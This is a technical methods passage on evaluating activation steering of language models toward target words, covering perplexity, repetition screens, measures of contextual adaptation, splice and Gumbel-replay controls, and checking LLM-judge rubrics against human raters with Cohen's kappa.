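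The instruction-tuned models were fluent partly because steering hardly affected them. Their concept-presence scores were barely higher than without steering, and most of their texts were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. High fluency after steering therefore means little unless the target word is also present.

Macocco and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning makes models resilient to steering is probably too general. Klerings and colleagues got their high success rates for verb tense on instruction-tuned models, after searching over every layer and a range of strengths. Herbster and colleagues raised the honesty score of an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model from 24 to 75 out of 100, even though a prompt told the model to deceive. Tense and honesty are different targets from carrots, but these results suggest that instruction-tuned models can be steered with the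 right settings.

### When a change in perplexity helps

Perplexity is more useful when compared with the baseline than as an absolute score, provided the experimenter checks separately for loops. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma 2-2B away from toxic text at a varying share of token positions. Both perplexity and the repetition of three- and four-word sequences rose as that share increased, so rising perplexity was a reasonable sign of damage in that set-up.

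Small changes are harder to interpret. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares two versions of a steering vector on 50 questions:

| Condition | Mean perplexity | Mean fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.27 | 4.16 |
| Plain vector | 2.48 | 3.98 |
| Corrected vector | 2.60 | 4.00 |

Steering raised perplexity and lowered fluency, as expected. But the corrected vector had higher perplexity than the plain one and also very slightly higher fluency, so perplexity doesn't show which vector produces better text.

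The model that computes perplexity must be unsteered. A steered model assigns a high probability to the target word and to whatever else the vector promotes, so it would give low perplexity to its own worst outputs. The unsteered version of the same model is biased towards the baseline, which it generated. Under greedy decoding, every baseline token is the one to which it assigned the highest probability, so even a good change will usually raise perplexity. An external model reduces this bias, and Macocco and colleagues used one, OLMo2-13B, for every condition.

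Successful steering also raises perplexity, because it puts the target word where the scoring model gives it a low probability. Suppose the average token in a 40-token text contributes 2.0 to the sum of negative log-probabilities, and the target word has a probability of 0.001 and contributes 6.9. Replacing one average token with the target word raises perplexity by about 13%, even though the text may be good. The experimenter can leave the target word's tokens out of the average but keep them in the scoring model's context. Coherent texts from the prompted condition that contain the word are a useful second baseline.

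The measurement should also control for length. Herbster and colleagues scored both steered and unsteered responses with the unsteered model, using only the first 50 tokens of each. This cutoff makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it misses any loop that starts later.

Some studies use "perplexity" for a different quantity, the steered model's perplexity on a fixed text written by people. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for a model steered against deception. With a vector built from activations at the end of the prompt, perplexity rose from 5.23 at strength 0.5 to 13.85 at strength 1.5. With a vector built from responses, it rose from 7.99 to 276. Random vectors left it near the baseline.

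Loops can't distort this measurement, because the text stays the same. It takes little compute and can rule out steering strengths that badly damage the model before any text is generated. But it measures how badly steering disrupts the prediction of ordinary prose, not whether the steered model's own sentences make sense.

### A cheap screen before the judge

A program can remove the most obvious failures before a judge reads anything. The standard measure of repetition is the share of $n$-word sequences that are repeats:

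$$\mathrm{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

For the carrot sentence written twice, there are 18 three-word sequences and 8 different ones, so $\mathrm{rep}_3$ is 56%. Unlike the type-token ratio, this measure hardly reacts to the normal return of "the" and "of". The following screen combines it with checks for fragments and for loops that start late:

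```
screen(prompt, output):
    words = words of the output
    if length(words) < 4:
        return "too short"
    if the prompt's last sentence plus the output has no verb:
        return "fragment"
    if rep_3(words) > 0.30:
        return "loop"
    if the output ends in one phrase, three or more times in a row,
       and these repeats cover at least 9 words:
        return "loop at the end"
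    if a sentence of 6 or more words occurs three times:
        return "repeated sentence"
    return "send to the judge"
```

The verb check includes the prompt because "an umbrella and her keys" has no verb but correctly completes "Nora picked up". The ending gets a separate check because a good beginning lowers the overall share of repetition. If a 100-word text repeats a five-word phrase throughout its last 30 words, $\mathrm{rep}_3$ may be only about 23%. The nine-word minimum keeps this check from flagging endings such as "no, no, no". When the token limit cuts off the last repeat, the program should ignore the unfinished part. These settings need tuning, as do the thresholds for bare words and runaway repetition.

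The detector in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) is similar. It flags texts in which one token dominates, repeated sequences of several lengths cover much of the text, or many near-identical tokens appear at the end. It is meant to catch only extreme repetition. This is sensible for a screen, because a judge can still catch a loop that the screen misses but can't restore a good text that the screen removes.

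Even so, a screen of this kind can miss many loops. For *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), reviewers read 81 outputs without knowing what the detectors had found, and classed 44 as repetitive. The first two judgments agreed on 69 of the 81 outputs, and a third settled the rest. A detector called Antidoom missed 18 of the 44 repetitive texts and wrongly flagged one other text, so its precision was 96% but its recall only 59%. Twelve of the missed texts were lists that had collapsed into repetition, and the other six repeated long blocks. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, such as genuine lists of US states, so these rates don't apply to ordinary outputs. Still, removing list numbers before counting repeats and looking for repeated passages as well as short phrases could catch more of these loops.

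Loops with changing words are the hardest to catch. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) prints part of a response in which Qwen3.5-9B repeated the question of whether to mention "the possibility of" one thing after another for about 20,000 tokens. The response stayed just below the repetition threshold because each round contained a new word. A steered model could do the same with "umbrella" in every sentence. Sentence embeddings may help, since they can match sentences that differ in a word or two. Herbster and colleagues used them to count sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn of a conversation. In their honesty test, this count showed more repetition with the fixed vector than with their other two steering methods, although judged coherence stayed close to the baseline under all three.

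Unsteered models also produce loops, so the screen has to run on the baseline continuations too. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of generations contained degenerate text, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. The rate can be much higher with greedy decoding. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a 2020 result in which 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in repetition.

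Experimenters should count texts that fail the screen as incoherent rather than discard them. Otherwise, they would judge a steering strength that ruins half the texts only by the other half, and over-steering would look harmless.

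## Judging whether the context has adapted to the word

A steered text can contain the target word and read well, yet differ from the baseline continuation by only one noun. Judging whether the context has adapted means comparing the two texts to see which words changed, where they are, and whether they fit the target word. This is the hardest of the three judgments to make reliably. Hanna and Ameisen made the most direct attempt at it, to answer a question about planning.

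### Why a study of planning needs the comparison

Many earlier studies of planning trained a small classifier to predict a later word from a model's activations, and treated success as evidence that the model had planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that only writes the even numbers in order would pass this test, because its next numbers are easy to predict, even though the task needs no plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme of a couplet from the activations of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at the line boundary, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on that information.

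Hanna and Ameisen therefore require evidence of backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to lead up to the later one. They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that lacks this evidence. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so "is" isn't evidence of backward planning.

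They also examined stories in which a model introduces a new animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. "Small" and "curious" would also suit a cat or a squirrel, so the model could have written them before settling on a fox. When they replaced the activations at the end of one story's prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, that animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

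The same reasoning applies to a steering vector. If only the target word changes, the direct route is enough to explain it.

### What Hanna and Ameisen steered and what they found

While studying couplets, Hanna and Ameisen noticed features that promote a particular rhyming word and are active before the model writes it. For example, a "night" feature could be active before "in the night". In the story experiment, they boosted these features to 3, 5 or 7 times their usual activation on 100 story fragments.

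A program checked whether the target word appeared, and a Claude Sonnet model judged coherence. The researchers also asked this model to judge adaptation, but its answers were unreliable, so they annotated 100 outputs per model by hand. When steering toward "own", for example, they looked for phrases such as "her own" and checked that the baseline contained nothing similar. They marked outputs that turned out to be incoherent as failures.

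Hanna and Ameisen chart the rise in presence and adaptation with model size, but they give only one rate as a number: 10% of outputs from the largest model met all three criteria. That figure averages over the three steering strengths, so a well-chosen strength might give a higher rate. Differences between neighbouring model sizes should also be interpreted with caution, because with 100 annotated outputs, an adaptation rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%.

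Hanna and Ameisen dropped outputs that matched the baseline up to the target word. The context in those outputs did not adapt before the word, so anyone repeating the experiment would overstate the rate of adaptation by leaving them out of the denominator. For example, if 200 coherent outputs contain the word and 80 of them match the baseline up to it, 120 remain for annotators to judge. If they find adaptation in 48 of those, the rate is 40% of the 120 but only 24% of the 200.

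Hanna and Ameisen are unsure what the features do, and suggest that they may boost short phrases that end in the word, such as "American dream". This would weaken the evidence that models plan, since a stock phrase requires little looking ahead. It matters less for scoring a text, because the target word still fits if the phrase leads naturally into it.

### The rubric

The judge's instructions are still useful as a written definition, even though Hanna and Ameisen discarded its answers on adaptation. The judge receives the prompt, the baseline continuation, the steered text and the target word. It answers four questions:

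- Does the steered text contain the exact word, ignoring capitals?
- Is the text coherent up to that word?
- Did the words immediately before the target change from the baseline in ways that accommodate it?
- How many words were added or changed there?

For the last two questions, the judge usually considers only the one to three words before the target. New or changed articles, prepositions, adjectives and other modifiers count as adaptations, as do changes to the form or tense of a verb, but the target itself doesn't. If the target is absent, the judge records no adaptation and a count of zero.

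The instructions include two worked examples. In the first, the prompt is "Once upon a time, there was a" and the target is "day". The baseline continues with "young girl named Lily", and the steered model writes "day when all the day of day day day". The correct answer is that the text has not adapted, because "day" has simply replaced "young".

"There was a day" is good English, but the model didn't have to adapt anything to make "day" fit, because the prompt supplied "There was a" and the target was the first word the model wrote. The later "when" does suit "day", but this rubric doesn't count words after the target.

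The second prompt introduces a little boy and stops before his name. In the baseline completion, he is called Timmy and loved to play with numbers. Steered toward "dream", the model writes "D. He had a recurring dream that he had". This counts as adapted because "he had a recurring" sets up the word. The odd name "D" may be an early effect of steering toward "dream", but the example still counts as coherent.

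The words before a target word can constrain it tightly or loosely. "A recurring" fits "dream", "nightmare", "theme" and not many other nouns. Hanna and Ameisen also credit "in the" with preparing for "night" in "She saw a cat in the night", although "in the" would suit "garden" or "kitchen" too. Both examples pass a yes-or-no test of adaptation, but "a recurring" is much stronger evidence.

Requiring the context to single out the target word would be too strict. *An Attention-Based Model for Predicting Contextual Informativeness and Curriculum Learning Applications* (Nam, Jurgens and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 review of two series of school reading books. Only 13% of the contexts pointed to the specific meaning of a new word, while 49% indicated its general category and 27% gave little information about it. If ordinary prose seldom identifies a word so precisely, steered text shouldn't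 have to either. The surrounding words only need to make the target a natural choice.

### Counting the changes in one pair of texts

In this invented example, the prompt is "Before she left the house, Nora" and the target word is "umbrella". The baseline is "picked up a slice of toast and ate it on the way to the bus", and the steered text is "picked up an umbrella and opened it on the way to the bus". Aligning them so that as many words as possible match in order gives:

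| Baseline | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| picked up | picked up | none |
| a | an | new article |
| slice of | | removed |
| toast | umbrella | the target word |
| and | and | none |
| ate | opened | new verb, after the target |
| it on the way to the bus | it on the way to the bus | none |

The three words before the target are "picked up an", and one of them is new, so the adaptation count is 1. The rubric doesn't count the removal of "slice of", although "a slice of umbrella" is absurd and the removal accounts for most of the adaptation. It also doesn't count "opened", which suits an umbrella much better than "ate" does.

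A program can record all three kinds of change separately:

```
changes(baseline, steered, accepted):
    t = position in steered of the first accepted form
    if there is none:
        return "no adaptation"
    match   = longest word sequence that both texts
              contain in the same order
    before  = words in steered[t-3 .. t-1] that are not in match
    after   = words in steered, from t+1 to the end of
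              the sentence, that are not in match
    gap_b   = baseline words between the last match before t
              and the first match after t
    gap_s   = steered words in the same gap, with the target
    removed = max(0, length(gap_b) - length(gap_s))
    return length(before), removed, length(after)
```

Here is what it returns for four steered versions of the same baseline. The target in the last row is "lantern".

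| Steered text | New before | Removed | New after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "picked up a slice of umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "picked up an umbrella and opened it on the way to the bus" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "picked up an old umbrella and shook it on the way to the bus" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "picked up a lantern and lit it on the way to the bus" | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The count before the target is a poor measure of how well a text has adapted. "An old umbrella" gets the highest count, but "an" is there because of "old", which could also describe a coat or a hat. When an adjective separates the article from the noun, the article carries no information about the noun. The lantern sentence has adapted as thoroughly as the first umbrella sentence, but its count before the target is zero because "a" was already there.

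The program can find the changed words, but a reader has to judge whether they make the context suit the target. To do this, the reader can cover the target and list other nouns that would fit. After "picked up a slice of", the nouns are foods, while after "picked up an" they include envelopes, apples and umbrellas.

The three-word window is also a compromise. It suits phrases such as "a recurring dream", and there is some evidence that models prepare for a word shortly before writing it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (units that copy information between positions) that carry the planned rhyme into the second line of a couplet. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but affect the predicted word only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second.

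A short window misses reasons given earlier in a sentence, though. In "saw the dark sky over the harbour and went back for her umbrella", the three words before the target are "back for her", which could also precede "keys" or "phone". The dark sky is the reason for the umbrella, but it falls outside the window. A reader should therefore judge everything from the end of the prompt to the target, and use the three-word count only to describe the immediate setting.

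### Adaptation before and after the word

If a steered model writes "an umbrella" and then "opened it", both "an" and "opened it" fit the target word. The model wrote "an" before "umbrella" appeared, so the steering vector, or something it set off, must have influenced that choice. But "umbrella" was already in the text when the model wrote "opened", so the model could use it as context like any other word, just as an unsteered model does when a person types the word.

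AutoLexSteer's test isolates adaptation after the word, because its prompts end right where the target belongs. Wang and colleagues print three continuations of "After the crash, the ambulance took him to the nearest", with "clinic" as the target:

| Condition | Continuation | New before | New after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | "hospital downtown" | | |
| Embedding vector | "hospital, where the clinic staff attended to him" | 2 | 4 |
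| Hangman vector | "clinic downtown" | 0 | 0 |

Counting changed words favours the embedding vector. The phrase "where the clinic staff" is good English, but the ambulance still takes the man to a hospital, so the sentence mentions a clinic without being about one.

To guard against this, Wang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to look for a real shift in meaning rather than surface copying, and not to reward a continuation merely for mentioning the target once. GPT-4o scores the steered text for alignment with the target, fluency and overall success. Under these instructions, "clinic downtown" is the better continuation because the man's destination has changed.

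The instruction separates use from mention but doesn't cover whether the surrounding words adapted. Replacing "hospital" with "clinic" in the baseline gives exactly "clinic downtown". A one-word replacement also gives "bank for safekeeping" and "teacher twice a week", which was "tutor twice a week" in the unsteered output. Three of the five Hangman continuations in Wang and colleagues' main comparison are therefore plain substitutions, which the experiment was designed to produce.

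In other continuations, the text after the target word adapts to it. When the prompt described travellers rushing with suitcases into "the busy", the unsteered model wrote "station to find their platform" and the steered model wrote "airport to catch their flight". Averaged vectors produced longer examples. When the prompt described a woman who needed a vaccine appointment "at the local", the unsteered model described a hospital with several wards and a busy emergency entrance, while the steered model wrote "clinic nearby, where the nurse could see her within twenty minutes".

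If a steered model writes "clinic" and then mentions a nurse, the steering vector may have had little to do with the nurse, since models normally continue in keeping with the words already written. An experimenter can test this by adding "clinic" to the prompt by hand and letting the unsteered model continue. If its continuations fit equally well, the vector contributed only the word "clinic". If the steered continuations fit less well, continued steering may be damaging the text after the word. The fit after the word matters to readers whatever its cause, so a report should give separate rates for adaptation before and after the word.

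To test whether the text before the target word adapts, the prompt has to end early enough for the model to write that text itself. Maar and colleagues steered answers to questions from a noun that takes "an" toward one that takes "a". In all 23 models they tested, the share of answers with "an" fell and the share with "a" rose. They added the vector only at the end of the question, so it was no longer acting directly when the model chose the article.

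The published examples for couplets show longer changes. One first line ends in "wing", and Gemma2 9B normally continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Swapping only the last word would have given "where true joy will light", but steering also changed the four words between "above" and the rhyme, and "golden" in particular suits light far better than it suits singing.

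### Changes that would have happened anyway

When the model samples its output, some of the changed words are due to chance. To find out how many, the experimenter needs two unsteered samples for each prompt. One serves as the baseline. The experimenter counts the changed words in the other the same way as in the steered text, with the window placed where the target appears in the steered text.

Suppose that, on average, 2.6 of the three words before the target are new in the steered texts, and 2.2 of the three words at the same positions are new in the second unsteered samples. Steering then accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.6 changed words. The same comparison works for a reader's verdicts. If a reader who doesn't know which texts are steered judges that 8% of the unsteered texts contain words that prepare for an umbrella, the rate for steered texts must be above 8% to suggest that steering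 adapted the context.

Under greedy decoding, two unsteered runs are identical, so this control always returns zero. But even a small disturbance that changes one token also changes the context for every later token. The random-vector control measures how much of the change comes from this effect.

A more elegant solution is to give both runs the same luck. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. At each position $t$, the program draws a random number $U_t(z)$ for every token $z$ in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest sum:

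$$y_t = \arg\max_z \big[\ell_t(z) + U_t(z)\big]$$

Here $\ell_t(z)$ is the token's logit. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability. The experimenter can store the numbers from the unsteered run and reuse them in the steered run.

For example, suppose "a" has a logit of 2.0 and "an" has 1.0, with random numbers of 0.3 and 0.8. The sums are 2.3 and 1.8, so the unsteered model writes "a". If steering raises the logit of "an" by 0.2, its sum becomes 2.0 and the model still writes "a". If steering raises it by 1.0, the sum becomes 2.8 and the model writes "an". If the steered run used new random numbers, "an" could have appeared even if steering had no effect.

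*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same replay to rewrite a piece of student work for a different target score while keeping it similar to the original. When steering toward a word, the replay works best until the two texts first differ. If the steered text then has one more or one fewer token than the original, every later token is sampled with the random numbers meant for its neighbour, and the two runs diverge again.

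Using shared random numbers also doesn't show that a change in the text supports the target word. Ravfogel and colleagues used them to test several common interventions and found considerable side effects. For instance, interventions on gender changed completions unrelated to gender.

The most extreme side effect of this kind is a change of topic. If the steered text continues "was born in Leeds in 1982 and owns an umbrella", nearly every word differs from the baseline, but only "an" has anything to do with the umbrella. A count over the whole text would still rate this as the most thorough adaptation. The short window reduces this error, and the topic score from the coherence check should detect the shift to Nora's biography, as should a comparison with texts steered toward "lantern".

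### Splicing the target into the baseline

Some target words fit without any change to the context. "Lantern" already fits after "picked up a", and a model that leaves a suitable sentence unchanged has not failed. A splice control can identify these cases, though it is a proposal here and not an established method.

The experimenter puts the target into the baseline in place of the word it aligns with and changes nothing else, even if the article is now wrong. "A slice of toast" becomes "a slice of umbrella", and "hospital downtown" becomes "clinic downtown". If the texts are too different to align, the experimenter can choose the place with a rule fixed in advance, such as replacing the first noun that matches the target in number.

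A reader then judges whether the spliced text makes sense. If it doesn't, the word didn't fit the baseline sentence, so a steered text that uses the word well must have changed the context. If the spliced text does make sense, the reader can't tell from this prompt whether the model can adapt, and the fair label is "no change needed".

Suppose 100 coherent steered texts contain the target word. For 30 of them, the spliced baseline reads well, so the sentence didn't need to change. Of the other 70, 21 adapted the context to the word. The adaptation rate is 30% where the sentence needed to change and 21% overall. A report should give both rates, because the overall rate alone could make a vector tested only on easy substitutions look unable to adapt the context.

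Spliced texts can also reveal careless scoring. The words around the target are unchanged in these texts, so any verdict of "adapted" is wrong. An experimenter can mix them with the steered texts without telling the judge. If the judge marks 15% of the spliced texts and 25% of the steered texts as adapted, most of the apparent adaptation in the steered texts may be error.

The control understates adaptation when a text changes more than it needs to. If the spliced sentence already reads well, the result is "no change needed", even when the steered model has written a better lead-in to the word. It is safer to record the reader's verdict on the steered text as well, and to keep that verdict whatever the splice shows.

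### How probable the target is after the steered words

If the words before the target prepare for it, a model without steering should also find the target likely at that point. This suggests a test that needs no judge. The experimenter cuts the steered text just before the target, switches the steering off, and reads the target's probability as the next word. The same reading on the baseline provides the comparison:

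$$G = \log p_0(w \mid x, s_{<t}) - \max_{j}\, \log p_0(w \mid x, b_{<j})$$

$p_0$ is the unsteered model's probability, $w$ is the target word, $x$ is the prompt, $s_{<t}$ is the steered text before the target, and $b_{<j}$ is the baseline text before position $j$. We use the baseline position up to $t$ where $w$ is most probable, so that the steered text doesn't score higher only because one particular baseline position was unsuitable for a noun.

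If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.2, the gain is $\log 200$, or about 5.3 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The next table uses invented values, with 0.001 as the highest probability of "umbrella" anywhere in the baseline.

| Steered words before the target | $p_0$("umbrella") | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| "picked up a slice of" | 0.000001 | −6.9 |
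| "was born in Leeds in 1982 and owns an" | 0.004 | 1.4 |
| "picked up an" | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| "saw the rain and went back for her" | 0.5 | 6.2 |

The test handles several cases where a word count fails. An inserted word gets a negative gain, a new topic gets a small gain despite its many new words, and the rain counts even though it lies outside the three-word window.

Applying this test to ordinary prose is another proposal, but work on rhyme has used similar tests. Maar and colleagues took the second line of each couplet, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model supply a new last word, so only the rest of the second line could indicate the rhyme. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often the other rhyme families appeared. The models recovered the target rhyme from steered lines about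 as often as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines.

A few words can strongly affect which word a reader expects next. In one of their examples, after a first line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally wrote that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered toward rhymes for "pain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain". A reader who sees only "enduring sun and" will probably guess "rain".

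Hanna and Ameisen's couplet test seems to contradict this, because steered lines prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. But they left the steering on while the model supplied the last word, and strong steering toward a rhyme can hide a modest difference between two contexts. In a version without steering, the model ended the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the original lines. They caution that the second figure is inflated because they had selected couplets that already rhymed. The first line of each couplet, which set up the original rhyme, also remained in the context. The two studies also used different models and interventions, so the design of the test may not explain the whole disagreement.

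For this test, the experimenter should therefore turn steering off before measuring the target's probability. The prompt can stay, because it precedes both texts and doesn't call for the target. If the target or a closely related word occurs earlier in the steered text, the model may repeat it, so only the first occurrence should count.

Grammar alone can produce a large gain. "Picked up an" rules out every noun that begins with a consonant sound, which makes "umbrella" more likely, but also "apple". Subtracting the gain of a control noun that takes the same article removes this effect. If the probability of "apple" rises from 0.002 to 0.15 after "picked up an", its gain is 4.3 nats, so only 1.0 of the 5.3 nats for "umbrella" is specific to that word, although the article is still a real adaptation. After "saw the rain and went back for her", "apple" might fall from 0.002 to 0.0005, a gain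 of −1.4 nats, so the 6.2-nat gain for "umbrella" becomes a specific gain of 7.6 nats.

The test is biased against targets that have a common synonym. Nam and colleagues studied how much a sentence helps a learner to infer a missing word. People gave a high score of 0.75 to a sentence missing the word "din", in which the barks and howls of dogs "created too much" of it for anyone to sleep. They gave −0.54 to a sentence missing "recluse", which said only that nobody could tell whether a man was one. The first context suits "din" very well, but a language model would probably write "noise" there and give "din" a low probability. Nam and colleagues also distinguish how predictable a word is from how much its context reveals about its meaning.

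Comparing with the baseline partly corrects for this, since "din" is rare in both texts. The experimenter can also add up the probabilities of the target and a few close synonyms in both texts. But the probability of "bank" doesn't show whether the word means a riverbank or a savings bank, and a probability based on the left context doesn't take into account anything after the target. A text with a high gain can therefore still become incoherent after the target, as in "umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus".

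## Building an LLM judge and checking it against people

When word counts and probabilities aren't enough to evaluate thousands of outputs, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts against a written rubric. Its scores are useful only if people who read the same texts would mostly agree with them, and how much they agree depends heavily on the criterion.

### What each call contains

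If a judge gives several scores in one reply, each score becomes context for the next. A low fluency score can then lower the adaptation score, even if the text around the target word suits it well. Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents this.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) used both separate and combined judge calls. Their steering method removes from the vector the variation that the target shares with other concepts. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, they used separate calls to score the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. For emotions and personality traits, they asked for all three scores in one call and told the judge not to blend them. They compared the judge with human raters only on the AxBench texts, so the comparison doesn't show whether telling the judge not to blend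 the scores worked.

Each call should contain only what its question needs:

| Call | Prompt | Output | Target word | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | only an unfinished last sentence | yes | no | no |
| Sense | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adaptation | yes | up to the target | yes | yes, cut to match |

A fluency judge that is told the target word might score a clumsy sentence too high because it contains the word, or count an ordinary second mention as repetition. No judge prompt should include the steering strength or the name of the method.

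The adaptation judge needs the baseline, which creates two new problems. A model may prefer whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. It may also favour the steered text if it can tell which one that is. The judge prompt of Wang and colleagues is open to both problems because it always presents the baseline first and labels the continuations "Base" and "Steered", which shows the judge which one is expected to be better.

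Zeng and colleagues guarded against both. They gave the judge the two texts without labels and in random order. They also randomized the question. For a happy-versus-sad vector, they asked either which text was happier or which was sadder, so a judge that always picked the steered text would be right only about half the time. They counted a tie as a failure.

When the target is a word, removing the labels doesn't hide which text was steered, because the text containing "umbrella" is obviously the steered one. The splice control avoids this by inserting the target into the baseline and cutting both texts right after it. The judge then decides in which text the preceding words suit the target better, for example "picked up a slice of umbrella" or "picked up an umbrella". Each pair should go to the judge in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, it counts as a tie, and the share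 of pairs where this happens measures the order effect.

### A short rubric for coherence and adaptation

This rubric splits coherence into fluency and sense. It is an original draft, so it needs the same testing as any other.

```
FLUENCY
  2  Every sentence is grammatical and reads naturally.
  1  The text has one or two faults, but the meaning is always clear.
  0  Some passage makes no grammatical sense, or a phrase keeps
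     repeating without adding anything.
  Ignore the topic, strange events, and a last sentence cut off
  by the length limit.
```

SENSE
  2  The people, objects and actions fit what came before.
  1  The text follows from the prompt, but one detail is hard
     to explain.
  0  The text no longer follows from the prompt, or something
     in it makes no sense in context.
  Ignore grammar. Accept odd events if they fit the story.

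ADAPTATION
  Texts A and B both end at the target word. Which one prepares
  better for this word in the sense given: A, B or neither?
  2  One text suits the word, and the other calls for
     a different kind of word.
  1  Both texts allow the word, but one gives it a reason
     or a setting.
  0  Neither text prepares better for the word.
  Ignore how many words differ.
```

The adaptation score counts only if the steered text is the better one. To score adaptation after the target word, the experimenter can add another judge call that shows the rest of the sentence.

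Worked examples make the levels concrete. These are invented, apart from the clinic prompt:

| Spliced baseline | Steered text | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| "picked up a slice of umbrella" | "picked up an umbrella" | 2 |
| "picked up a slice of umbrella" | "was born in Leeds in 1982 and owns an umbrella" | 2 |
| "picked up her umbrella" | "saw the rain and went back for her umbrella" | 1 |
| "took him to the nearest clinic" | "took him to the nearest clinic" | 0 |

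The text about Leeds gets full marks for adaptation because "owns an" fits "umbrella" and "a slice of" would not. It gets 0 for sense as a continuation of a prompt about Nora leaving the house. A judge that also marks it down for adaptation is mixing the two criteria.

Examples work best when they differ only in the quality under test. In the emotion and personality prompt of Xenos and colleagues, three sample passages illustrate fluency scores of 15, 55 and 95 out of 100. All three describe someone shopping for groceries, so the judge can't attribute the difference in scores to the topic. The prompt also states that strongly expressing the emotion does not in itself make a text off-task. A sense rubric for target words needs a similar line, or the judge may treat the mere appearance of a target word such as "umbrella" as a fault.

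The rubric also has to specify whether the score or the explanation comes first. AxBench has the judge explain before scoring, on the usual assumption that a model judges better after reasoning. But Macocco and colleagues found that their judge agreed more with human raters when the score came first, which also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. They don't report how much agreement improved, and they tested only one judge model, so both orders are worth trying on a small set of human-scored texts.

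### Two ways to ask whether a concept is present

The AxBench prompt for concepts gives contradictory instructions. The judge must rate the concept's presence "without regard for grammar or logical coherence", but must also reserve the top score of 2 for "stronger and more natural integration" and give 1 to awkward incorporation. A judge following the first instruction could give "a slice of umbrella" a 2 because the concept is clearly present, while one following the score definitions would give it a 1 because the phrase is awkward. The score therefore mixes how much of the concept is present, how smoothly the sentence reads and how well the concept fits the context.

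When Xenos and colleagues prepared the prompt for human raters, they noticed that people marked down out-of-place insertions, which steering often produces. They revised the instructions to tell raters to ignore whether the concept belongs in the response, and explained that "natural" refers only to how the concept is worked into the sentences. This separates presence from fit much better, but it deliberately leaves out whether the concept belongs, which an adaptation judge has to assess.

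Neither version suits a single target word. The human rubric gives 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a concept developed throughout the text. "An umbrella, because the sky over the harbour had gone dark" mentions the umbrella once and might get 1, while a lecture on nylon and umbrella ribs would get 2. For a single word, a program should check whether the word appears, and the judge should rate only fluency, sense and adaptation.

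The revision also complicates the comparison between people and the judge. The judge prompts in the paper keep AxBench's original wording, so the human raters answered a clearer question. They had also read the instruction before rating the concept, whereas the judge had not. These differences may explain some of the disagreement on concept scores.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The plainest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which the judge and a person give the same score. It can be high by chance if most texts get the same score anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

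$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the person each assigned scores at random but used each score as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Wang and colleagues checked their judge on 200 steered continuations, spread over all 15 target words and all three prefix types. Three graduate students in language processing, who didn't know which system had produced each text, scored them from 0 to 2. Wang and colleagues counted 1 and 2 as success and took the majority vote. The judge agreed with that vote on 87% of the texts, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.79. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

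| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 57 | 11 | 68 |
| Judge: failure | 15 | 117 | 132 |
| Total | 72 | 128 | 200 |

The judge calls 34% of the texts successes, and the people call 36% of them successes. Chance agreement is therefore $0.34 \times 0.36 + 0.66 \times 0.64 = 0.545$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.71$$

A judge that answered "failure" every time would agree with the people on 64% of the texts and have a kappa of 0.

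A kappa of 0.71 is good, but it applies to the merged label. Merging 1 and 2 removes the difference between a partial and a clear shift toward the target, which is the distinction most relevant to adaptation. The sample may have contained few partial shifts anyway. If 34% of texts succeed, the average score can be at most 0.68, and only if every success scores 2. The average score over the three prefix types in the main experiment was 0.71. Sampling error can explain the small excess, but such a high average suggests that most successes in the sample scored 2.

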